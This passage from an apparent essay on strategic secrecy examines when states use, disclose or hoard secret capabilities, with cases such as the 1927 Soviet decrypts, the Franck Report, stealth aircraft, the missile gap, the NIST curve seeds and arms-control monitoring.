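They did not find it, as the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, admitted to Parliament on May 24. He needed other evidence to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, so he read out Soviet telegrams. Hansard (1927), the official record of debates, gives their dates, senders and numbered paragraphs. Partway through one, Baldwin said that "there is one word missing". He had revealed to Moscow that his text was incomplete, as one would expect from a partly solved cipher. The German investigators of 1917 had taken a complete text as evidence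 against code-breaking.

Two days later the opposition Labour politician J. R. Clynes told the Commons that the raid was "so obviously a failure" that the government now had to justify it, according to Hansard. He demanded an inquiry based on all the relevant documents, some of which the government had published by then. Once the government had used secret evidence in a public argument, its critics had a fair reason to ask for more.

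Moscow changed to the one-time pad, which combines each message with a list of random digits that only the sender and receiver have and never reuse. If both follow the rules, nobody can break it. *British SIGINT and the Bear, 1919-1941* (McKay, 1997), which draws on the code-breakers' own archive, found that Soviet diplomatic messages then resisted British attack for some time. Britain could still read some other Soviet traffic, including, from 1930, messages of the Comintern, Moscow's organisation for directing foreign communist parties.

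Baldwin's government may have underestimated the risk because earlier disclosures had done less damage. McKay writes that the British had already leaked their success spectacularly and that the Soviets had changed their ciphers in response, but the code-breakers still managed to read the traffic for some time. This made the source look safer than it was, because each leak gave the Soviets a stronger reason to accept the cost and inconvenience of one-time pads.

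Britain got little in return. It had used a decrypt in 1917 to help bring the United States into the First World War, but the several it used in 1927 defended a decision that the government's majority in Parliament would have approved anyway. Britain and the Soviet Union restored relations in 1929. If Baldwin had relied on the papers the police did find, his speech would have been weaker, but Britain would have kept a valuable source.

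### Signs of overuse and of hoarding

An owner is overusing a secret when the results are better than its cover story can explain. Suppose that reconnaissance aircraft would normally find one convoy in four, but a navy intercepts nine out of ten. Aircraft would do that well by luck only about once in 34,000 tries, so a careful enemy will stop believing that they found the convoys. The navy can avoid this by letting some targets go, as the Admiralty tried to do in 1941.

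Changes in the rival's behaviour are another warning, especially if the rival keeps changing its procedures soon after the owner's operations. A code-breaker may be able to read the rival's messages about its suspicions. Inside the owner's government, the danger grows when officials want to use the secret for purposes that another source would serve nearly as well. Baldwin's speech was an extreme case.

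Hoarding is harder to notice, because nothing visibly goes wrong. One sign is that nobody can name an event important enough to justify using the secret. Another is that such events have passed without anyone considering using it. Even if no one records the loss, an owner that waits a year in the starting example loses 19% of the secret's value on average, through the delay and the chance that the secret will be lost. If *P* falls to 0.5, the loss is 55%. An owner that set its threshold before AI made flaws easier to find should therefore recalculate it.

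The threshold falls to zero when *P* is no higher than *S*, because using the secret then adds no risk. This can happen when a rival is about to replace the cipher or software anyway. An owner that knows when the change will happen has little reason to save the secret past that date, although a code-breaker can still read old messages it has recorded.

Waiting to use a secret can also be a mistake during a long peace. Important events are rarer than in wartime, but the secret can still leak or be rediscovered, so a state that saves it for the next crisis may lose it before the crisis comes. Axelrod notes that such a state has an incentive to use the secret in peacetime to influence its rival's defence spending.

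## How to make a capability believed

A state that wants a secret capability to deter a rival, or to influence the rival's spending, has to make the rival believe the capability exists. Announcing the capability does little by itself, because a state that is bluffing can make the same announcement. Evidence should persuade the rival only to the extent that a state with the capability is more likely to produce it than a state that is bluffing.

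Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a new weapon. If 90% of owners would announce it, and 60% of states with nothing would too, the announcement should raise the rival's estimate only to 27%:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

If the state instead stages a test that 90% of owners could pass but only 5% of bluffers, the estimate should rise to 82%.

An owner can make its evidence hard to fake by accepting a loss or risk that a bluffer would not accept, running a test the rival can observe, admitting inspectors, or using the capability. The first method often shows resolve rather than capability. For example, a leader who publicly promises to fight for an island would be embarrassed to back down, so the promise is some evidence of resolve, but it doesn't show that the navy could hold the island. Jensen notes that most research on signalling concerns resolve,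 not military power. A test is most convincing when the rival can follow it with its own radars or satellites. Inspectors can look more closely, but they may also learn how the capability works. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem for some mathematical claims.

### The ladder of disclosure

An owner can choose among several steps, listed here in order of how much they usually give away.

| Step | What the owner does | What the rival learns | What the rival can still doubt |
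|---|---|---|---|
| **Hint** | Suggests that it has something new | That there may be something to look for | Whether it exists |
| **Opacity** | Neither confirms nor denies what others believe | Little beyond what it suspected | Number, quality and readiness |
| **Private briefing** | Shows evidence to chosen governments | Everything in the briefing, if it is present or someone leaks | Whatever the owner left out |
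| **Public demonstration** | Displays or tests the capability openly | That it works, and roughly how well | Whether it would work in war |
| **Use** | Employs it against an enemy | Its real effects, and sometimes the wreckage | How many more there are |

China's missile test ranges contain realistic mock-ups of American bases in Japan. Mahnken lists them as a deliberate display for satellites to see. American analysts can infer from them what the missiles are for without learning much about how they work.

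The most revealing step is not always the most persuasive. An ally may learn more from an hour with the test records than from a parade. An owner has reason to start with the least revealing step that might work, because the owner can usually reveal more later but can't make a rival forget what it has seen.

### The atomic bomb in 1945

In June 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, a committee of seven scientists at the University of Chicago considered how the United States should reveal the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the country for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. It argued that safety would have to come from an international agreement, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust the United States to keep one. The committee therefore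 proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. The United States could still use the bomb against Japan later if the allies and the American public approved.

This proposal assumed that international control was possible. If it was not, the committee thought the United States should delay revealing the bomb. A nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and the Americans needed another five or six years to build a substantial stockpile by cheaper methods. Until then, the committee thought, it was better for other countries to enter the race reluctantly, without knowing that the "thing does work". It expected them to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The first Soviet test came four years later, but the committee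 did not know that Klaus Fuchs was already passing on the design.

Five days after the report, four senior physicists who advised the government wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could propose no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war". They did recommend telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the government's Interim Committee wanted President Truman to tell the allies only that the Americans had a new type of weapon and planned to use it.

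Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power* that the Franck committee wanted a demonstration to impress the allies and prepare for arms control, while the physicists considered only whether it would make Japan surrender. A demonstration might have failed to make Japan surrender and still been useful with the allies.

In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947), Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war, argued against a demonstration because the bomb might fail, there were none to waste, and only a tremendous shock would make Japan's leaders surrender. History News Network reports that the Truman administration commissioned the article to quell criticism and that McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it, so it is best read as a defence of the decision.

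There was a real risk that a demonstration would fail, because the New Mexico test in July had not tested the mechanism for exploding a falling bomb at a set height. A dud in front of witnesses would have been worse than no demonstration. The shortage of bombs is a weaker argument against a demonstration, since a third bomb would have been ready less than two weeks after Hiroshima and the Americans did not plan to invade Japan until November.

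It is harder to say whether a demonstration could have shocked Japan's leaders. Von Hippel and Yoshida calculate that the fireball from a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness within about eight seconds. Few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting evidence. A bomb over a forest near Tokyo would have left felled and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide. But even that might not have convinced Japan's military leaders, who reportedly told the cabinet after Hiroshima that the bomb could have been a conventional one.

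The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb worked and roughly what it could do to a city. Six days later the United States published an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report described the physics and the main ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium, but not the design of the bomb. It also gave the project's scientists a guide to what they could discuss in public.

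The report carefully limited what it disclosed, but this could not protect the design from a government that had already stolen it. It revealed which production methods had worked, which could save rivals from dead ends, but its descriptions were too general for anyone to build a plant from them.

### Stealth aircraft and Soviet spending

Mahnken describes four American programs that combined publicity and secrecy in different ways.

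| Program | What the United States showed | What it hid |
|---|---|---|
| **B-1 bomber** | The program and its rough performance, from the start | Some technical details |
| **F-117 stealth attack aircraft** | That stealth technology existed, in 1980; the aircraft itself, in 1988 | That the aircraft had been operational since 1983 |
| **B-2 stealth bomber** | The contractor in 1981, the total cost in 1986 and the aircraft in 1988 | The features that made it hard to detect |
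| **Homing Overlay missile-defence tests** | The tests, and a successful interception in 1984 | A plan to fake a hit, and changes that made the target easier to find |

The B-1 was designed to fly under Soviet radar. The Soviet Union had spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons from 1945 to the early 1960s, so American strategists expected a new low-flying bomber to encourage it to spend more on air defence. They preferred this to Soviet spending on weapons that could attack the United States.

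Stealth aircraft reduce the radar and heat signals that defenders use to find them. The United States had unusually good evidence that the Soviets could not counter them quickly. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the Americans from 1977 to 1985. In 1985, American intelligence agencies estimated that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least ten years. By Green and Long's reasoning, this made disclosure fairly safe.

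But domestic politics also influenced the timing. President Carter's defence secretary announced stealth technology during the 1980 election campaign, partly to answer criticism that Carter had cancelled the B-1 and partly because the program would soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. Mahnken, writing in War on the Rocks, describes the unveilings as part of a decades-long effort to impose costs on the Soviet Union. They may have helped that effort, but officials did not choose the dates for that reason alone.

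The evidence that disclosure changed Soviet spending is weak. Mahnken, citing Peter Westwick's history of stealth, reports that the Soviet air defence budget grew by 8% a year after the F-117 was deployed. That growth began several years before the 1988 unveiling, which therefore can't have started it. The 1980 announcement and press reports, which had mentioned stealth since 1975, might have contributed. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress in 1987 that American bombers had forced the Soviets to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on air defence. He was asking for money for bombers, and his figure does not separate spending caused by the bombers from what the Soviets would have spent anyway.

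Two earlier Soviet weapons are better evidence that a visible program can misdirect a rival. The Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile in response to American plans for fast, high-flying aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. Both weapons were expensive, and neither was well suited to stopping the low-flying bombers that the United States used instead. However, the United States had not intended to cause this waste. Mahnken also warns that imposing costs worked against the Soviet Union, whose economy was much smaller than the American one, and is less likely to work against China.

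### A faked hit and a real one

In the Homing Overlay tests of 1983 and 1984, the US Army tried to hit a missile warhead in flight with an interceptor. The testers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The early attempts missed by too much for this to work, but the fourth, in June 1984, hit the target.

In 1993 a newspaper alleged that the fourth test was rigged. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says" quotes an officer as saying that the deception program "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" and that others had misused it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, then examined the test records.

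According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), the hit in the fourth test was real. The interceptor found the target with its own sensor and destroyed it by colliding with it. Officials had made the target easier to detect in infrared and had not told Congress about this or about the deception plan. GAO also found that the Defense Department had dropped the plan before the third test, but Mahnken describes it as still in place then. GAO's account is probably more reliable on this point.

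The Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled that his leaders treated Reagan's missile-defence plan as a real threat. Their view came from the president's announcement and a general respect for American technology, so his account doesn't show that the tests changed Soviet spending. But the deception did give people reason to doubt the real hit once they learned of the plan to fake one.

### Revealing a capability during a crisis

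Mahnken thinks disclosure works best in peacetime, because a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons that brought two states to the edge of war. Jensen and his co-authors at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, are more optimistic about disclosure during crises. They used a mathematical model in which an aggressor and a defender bargain without knowing each other's strength to study when it would be rational to reveal a hidden capability.

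Each of their three reasons applies in a different situation. A state can reveal a capability as a substitute for military action if it is much stronger than its rival realises. If the two are about equally strong and the rival is taking reckless risks, the disclosure may make the rival reconsider. A state can also reveal a new weapon to compensate for poor performance in another war. They expect Russia to show off new weapons for this reason, after its losses in Ukraine.

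The study's main illustrations are imagined crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, so they show when disclosure could make sense but not how often it works. The advice to compensate for weakness is also problematic because a state that looks weak has the most to gain by bluffing, which gives its rival good reason to doubt what it reveals. Such a state therefore needs especially strong evidence to be believed.

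All three strategies work only if the rival notices the disclosure and draws the intended conclusion. Jensen and his co-authors therefore want governments to prepare the diplomacy and messages in advance. They also want better intelligence on how a rival's leaders judge military strength, since a display that impresses engineers may mean little to them.

### Sputnik and the value of being seen

Some capabilities are valuable mainly because others admire them. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. A secret satellite would have brought the country no prestige. Sputnik carried a radio transmitter that amateurs around the world could hear, so they could confirm the launch without relying on Soviet claims.

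The launch also made an earlier Soviet claim more believable. In August, Moscow had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, but many in the West doubted it. Sputnik went up on a version of the same rocket, which showed that the Soviets could carry a heavy load at the necessary speed. It did not show that a warhead could survive reentry, and the warhead in the August test had broken up. The Soviets kept the identity of their chief designer, Sergei Korolev, secret until he died in 1966.

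The publicity had a drawback. A technical history by IDA, an American defence research institute, reports that the missile test and Sputnik together led the United States to speed up its work on missile defence.

### How ambiguity can deter

Israel has never officially confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons, although other governments widely believe that it does. Its leaders say only that Israel will not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East. Israel kept this policy of opacity even after the 1986 publication of photographs that Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, had taken inside an Israeli nuclear plant. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites the explanation that opacity lets Israel deter attacks without inviting sanctions or an arms race. Other governments can believe the weapons exist without having to respond to an announcement.

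Iraq used ambiguity to hide its lack of chemical and biological weapons. It had them in the early 1990s but not at the end of the decade. When Saddam Hussein told his closest advisers that none were left, he rejected a suggestion to prove this to the world, because he thought proof would encourage his enemies to attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this strategy "deterrence by doubt".

In one model, a small country decides whether to pay for a weapons program, and a big power then decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always does, or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small country is probably unarmed. The small country doesn't know which. There is also a slight chance that the small country is "crazy", meaning it might, for example, give its weapons to terrorists.

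Ambiguity can reduce the incentive to arm. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 40% of big powers are doves, 40% opportunists and 20% hawks. The small country loses 10 if attacked while unarmed and 5 if attacked while armed. A weapons program costs 2 and always succeeds.

| | Everyone knows whether it is armed | Nobody knows whether it is armed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if unarmed | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
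| Expected loss if armed | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Value of having the weapons | 5 | 2 |

If everyone knows whether a country has weapons, it always arms, because weapons deter opportunists and reduce the damage from any attack. When opportunists can't tell whether the country is armed, having weapons no longer changes the chance of attack. The weapons are then worth just what they cost, and the country can sometimes do without them.

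The country can't always go without the weapons, because the big power would realise this and every opportunist would attack. If opportunists vary evenly in how much they would gain from attacking, the chance of attack settles at 0.4 when the country arms half the time. If it armed more often, fewer opportunists would attack and the weapons would not be worth their price. If it armed less often, the reverse would happen.

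In the model, an armed country stays silent about its weapons even though revealing them would deter the opportunists. The big power would take the announcement as a sign that the country was crazy, and might attack for that reason. Demanding inspections can also backfire, because a small country that expects inspectors to reveal the truth has more reason to arm before they arrive.

Ambiguity can leave the country that practises it worse off. In the example, the country's expected loss is 4 under ambiguity, compared with 1 + 2 = 3 if it paid for the weapons and everyone knew it had them. The difference comes from opportunists who attack an armed country by mistake.

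Iraq's policy also failed because years of encouraging suspicion left the country unable to make a true denial believable quickly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders feared that Iraq might pass weapons to terrorists. In the model's terms, they thought Saddam might be crazy, and doubt about his weapons became a reason to attack. Iraq readmitted inspectors in late 2002 and declared that it had no such weapons, but the United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

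The model fits Israel less well, because few governments seriously doubt that Israel is armed. It assumes that inspectors never make mistakes and that secret weapons bring no prestige. A government that badly wanted prestige would reveal its capability, as the Soviet Union did with Sputnik.

### When a signal backfires

A demonstration may reveal too much to the rival, and using the capability is riskier still because the owner can lose the equipment. In 1999 Serbian forces shot down an F-117 and reportedly gave Russia parts of it, the kind that years of controlled disclosure had kept out of Russian hands. An owner planning a demonstration should ask what the rival could measure or recover, and whether a less capable version would persuade it just as well.

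Even an undiscovered bluff takes work, because its owner has to keep the deception consistent. Mahnken suggests that the United States might sometimes hint at weapons that do not exist, but reports that officials ended the Homing Overlay deception partly because discovery would have damaged the reputation of American technology. A bluff about a weapon is also most dangerous when the rival believes it enough to arm against it, as the United States did in response to exaggerated Soviet missile claims.

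A rival may believe a signal but misunderstand its purpose. Mahnken proposes showing that the United States could threaten a competitor's nuclear forces and command network, so that the competitor spends more on protecting them and less on other weapons. But this carries the same "use them or lose them" danger as the American plan to sink Soviet missile submarines. The Franck committee tried to avoid such a misunderstanding by combining its proposed demonstration with an offer to give up the bomb under international supervision. The offer would have made clear what the United States wanted, which the explosion alone could not do.

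## How to judge what a rival is hiding

Published results set only a lower limit on what a rival can do. *The Coming CRQC Blackout* points out that a quantum computing laboratory that found nothing leaves the same scientific record as one under orders not to publish. Even an open laboratory usually takes 6 to 18 months to turn a result into a paper.

Only results that others can check set a lower limit on a rival's capabilities, since a rival may boast of things it can't do. Outsiders can't tell how far its true capabilities exceed that limit. In the cr.yp.to blog post *As expensive as a plane flight* (2025), the cryptographer who coined the term "post-quantum cryptography" estimates that secret attackers are about three years ahead of the public in building quantum computers, but would not be surprised by one year or five.

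### How much silence should change an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks a rival laboratory has a 50% chance of finding nothing new this year, a 40% chance of a harmless result and a 10% chance of a dangerous one. The laboratory would publish a harmless result 90% of the time, but never a dangerous one. By the end of the year, it has published nothing.

The analyst multiplies the chance of each outcome by the chance that silence would follow it. This gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 for nothing new, 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for a harmless result and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for a dangerous one. The chance of a dangerous result is now

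0.10 / (0.50 + 0.04 + 0.10) = 16%

The silence has nearly ruled out a harmless result, but the laboratory has most likely found nothing. The answer changes if the laboratory has different habits:

| | Publishes only new results | Also publishes routine work | Never publishes anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of silence if it found nothing | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance of silence after a harmless result | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
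| Chance of silence after a dangerous result | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance of a dangerous result, given silence** | **16%** | **42%** | **10%** |

Silence is most alarming from a laboratory that used to publish steadily, even in years when it had little to report. A state with a secret to protect therefore has good reason to keep its scientists publishing routine papers. Silence from a laboratory that never publishes should not change the estimate of what a rival is hiding.

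### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving as a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, he searched American journals for responses to this work. He found none, and saw that papers on fission had stopped appearing altogether. He concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on a bomb.

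Flyorov first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former superior, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. Kurchatov did not reply, so in April Flyorov wrote to Stalin. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he warned that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

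Flyorov was right, and his evidence was strong. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, so its leading researchers were unlikely to have all lost interest at once. But American physicists had begun holding back papers in 1940, before their government had decided to build a bomb. A reader who noticed the gap that summer would have reached Flyorov's conclusion too early. That reader could infer from the silence that the physicists thought their subject was dangerous, but not how far they had got.

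The letter probably had less influence than the story suggests. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Stalin started a small program in late 1942 or early 1943, after prodding from his scientists and spies. The missing papers were still a useful check on the spies' reports, because a foreign government could have fed the spies false information much more easily than it could have stopped a whole field of physics from publishing.

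### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American analysts in the 1950s made the opposite mistake and credited the Soviet Union with weapons it did not have. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 of a new heavy bomber, the M-4. According to a widely repeated account, the Soviets had flown some of the same aircraft past twice. American intelligence estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build and assumed the Soviets would want that many. Some forecasts reached 800 heavy bombers by 1960.

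American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956 and found far fewer bombers on the airfields than the forecasts implied, and the "bomber gap" faded from the estimates. By 1960, the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 long-range bombers, while the United States had more than 500 B-52s. The Soviets had decided to spend their money on missiles instead.

A "missile gap" soon replaced it. After the Soviet missile test and Sputnik in 1957, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the world to think his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. In November 1959 he said that one factory had made 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, later recalled asking his father how he could say such things when the country had only two or three. Khrushchev answered that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

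Many did, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The official estimates came down only slowly:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| **Actual number, September 1961** | **About four launchers, apart from test pads** |

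The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the army and navy.

U-2 flights had found no large missile force by May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down and the flights stopped. But they had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so anyone who believed in the missile gap could suppose that the missiles were somewhere else. If photographs cover a random 15% of the possible sites, a single base has a 0.85 chance of escaping notice, but 20 bases would all escape with probability 0.85<sup>20</sup> = 0.04. An incomplete search is therefore fairly good evidence against a large force but very poor evidence against a small one. The evidence is weaker if the rival can guess where the aircraft will fly.

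Satellites removed most of this doubt. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. After several more missions, analysts had seen most of the places where they expected missiles, and this led to the September 1961 estimate.

The Kennedy administration then had to decide whether to reveal what it knew. Khrushchev was demanding that Western troops leave West Berlin, and his threats rested partly on missiles he did not have. If the administration kept quiet, he might think his bluff was still working and press harder. On October 21, 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that the American forces left after a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as powerful as the forces the Soviets could attack with. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable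 that the United States had to accept Soviet boasts at face value.

Gilpatric's speech was a good example of selective disclosure, because he announced what the United States had concluded without mentioning the satellites. The speech reassured allies who had worried about Soviet superiority. Khrushchev was easy to convince, because he knew how few missiles he had and could tell that the Americans now knew too. But the speech also made him look weak, and some historians think this helped persuade him to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba the following year.

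### Suspecting a secret that was not there

Khrushchev wanted people to believe in his missiles, but suspicion can also grow around someone who is hiding nothing. This happened with a set of American encryption standards. In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published several elliptic curves, equations used for digital signatures. An arbitrary number called a seed determines part of each curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

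People worried that the NSA might have tried one seed after another until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the suspicion was reasonable, since the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The best innocent explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could find a phrase that produced them.

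In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers used its AI model Claude to find that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator. The NSA's program started the generator from the computer's clock, drew 20 bytes at a time and tested each draw until one produced a valid curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, repeated the procedure and got the same seeds. The seed for P-256, the best-known curve, was the 1,842nd draw in a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

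This leaves very little room for a backdoor. Even if the NSA had been able to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, it would have had only about 2<sup>26</sup> starting times. Valsorda also lets it choose among the first 16 suitable curves from each, which gives 2<sup>30</sup> possibilities. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness, but it relied on 2<sup>70</sup> possibilities, about a trillion times as many. Nobody knows why the NSA published only about half of the valid seeds its program produced.

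Most specialists already trusted the curves, but Valsorda thinks years of speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography. The NSA could have prevented that harm by publishing its program along with the seeds. By the time people asked, the agency's employees misremembered what they had done, so they could not have cleared themselves even if they had wanted to.

The mistaken belief that Iraq was hiding banned weapons did far more harm. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that American intelligence analysts based their 2002 conclusion almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its weapons programs well before, so the analysts were not surprised to find no direct evidence of new ones. But finding nothing should have made them at least slightly less confident that the weapons existed, unless they thought Iraq could hide everything perfectly.

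American officials also treated Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programs also handled his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

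Coe and Vaynman reject the common view that Saddam was practising deterrence by doubt against Iran. Their explanation, that he wanted to keep his enemies out, has better evidence in the disputes over particular sites, such as his palaces. He could still have had both motives, since a leader who fears his enemies may also want to leave them unsure of his strength. Either motive would have led Iraq to obstruct the inspectors even if it had no weapons, so its obstruction was weak evidence that it had them.

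### Which signs are hard to hide

An analyst can learn more from things that a secret program can't do without. They are listed here from hardest to easiest to hide:

| Sign | What gives it away | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Construction** | Satellites can watch a large site for years | The site may have a civilian use, or stand half empty |
| **Power** | Power lines, substations and cooling equipment | Ordinary factories may use as much |
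| **Purchases** | Few firms sell specialised equipment, and they keep records | Front companies can place the orders |
| **Hiring** | Experts change jobs and stop publishing | They may have other reasons, or leave gradually |
| **Algorithms and software** | Usually nothing, without a spy or a leak | Seeing no progress tells an analyst almost nothing |

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships by treaty without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could see a battleship under construction. They reached no such agreement on aircraft. Coe and Vaynman explain that a factory making airliners could soon switch to bombers, so counting a country's military aircraft would have revealed little about how many it could field in a war.

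Experts disagree about how much the visible signs would reveal. In a 2023 essay, Edward Parker argued that a code-breaking quantum computer probably could not stay secret. He expected the best scientists to stop publishing in journals and the machine to draw about 125 megawatts. The cr.yp.to post replies that Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's DES designers, stopped publishing attacks more than twenty years ago, when he left for a research institute that the NSA controls. It adds that 125 megawatts is roughly what a Boeing 747 uses in flight.

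The comparison with an airliner is better evidence that a government could afford the power than that it could hide the machine. A building that drew 125 megawatts would be visible, but it might look like any other large data centre. Parker's figure assumed 20 million quantum bits at about 6 watts each. In 2026 Google estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 could break a widely used form of elliptic-curve encryption. At 6 watts each, that machine would need only about 3 megawatts. Better algorithms have therefore made the hardware easier to hide, and outsiders can't see the algorithms themselves.

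*The Coming CRQC Blackout* suggests watching how governments protect themselves. The NSA turned away from elliptic-curve cryptography in 2015, years before standards for its replacements existed. The decision may have reflected something the agency knew, but it may equally have been caution.

### Why inspection may not settle the question

A rival could end the guessing by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to this, despite the cost of arms races, because the inspection needed to reassure one side may also reveal enough for that side to attack the other. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its defences are.

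They express this as two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating a bad bet, but it must not give the monitoring side so much military advantage that it would rather attack, or arm, than keep the agreement. Suppose a state that cheats has a chance *a* of getting its weapons within a year, and monitoring has a chance *m* of catching it if it doesn't. Cheating costs *k*, the weapons would be worth *G*, and the state would lose benefits worth *S* if the agreement ended. Leaving out the discount for future years, it will comply if

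[*a* + *m*(1 − *a*)] × *S* ≥ *a* × *G* − *k*

With invented values of *a* = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, monitoring has to catch at least 38% of attempts. If satellites catch 20% and adding visits to a few declared factories would raise this to 50%, the two together are enough. But if the state could arm faster, raising *a* to 0.3, monitoring has to catch 71%. That might require letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, which a state that feared an attack would refuse.

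A better inspection method can help, as the negotiations for the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles show. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not safely accept such inspections itself. The two sides later agreed on narrower ones, including a sensor at one missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

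Coe and Vaynman count this as support for their theory, but the Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Leaders who want an agreement may persuade themselves that inspections carry little risk, in which case the supposed danger of inspection explains less than it seems to.

Better technology doesn't always make agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a sensor that makes cheating easier to detect may also gather more military secrets. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) applies this to AI, where records that show whether a computing centre kept to an agreed limit could also reveal its bottlenecks and military work. The monitoring side can keep those records, so a state that hands them over has to consider what its rival might learn from them years later with better tools.

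## What disclosure does to the pace and danger of a race

A rival that learns it is behind may give up or work harder. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of how it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company started a dedicated effort within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. The rumours probably mattered because they suggested that the problem could be solved and that there was still time to solve it first.

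A rival that hears of a success learns both that something can be done and that somebody is ahead. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and competing for it costs 20. A company thinks there is a 30% chance that the problem can be solved, and a 50% chance that it would win if so. Its expected gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, so it stays out. A competitor then announces that it has done half the work. The company is now sure the problem can be solved, but its chance of winning falls. If that chance falls to 30%, the expected gain is 30, so the company enters and the announcement has created a race. If it falls to 10%, the expected gain is 10, and the company still stays out.

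A more optimistic company, which had put the chance of a solution at 60%, would already have been competing. It would quit if the announcement cut its chance of winning to 10%. To discourage a rival, an owner therefore needs a lead that the rival can't close. Announcing that lead is safer if everyone already believed the goal was possible.

### When firms announce a breakthrough

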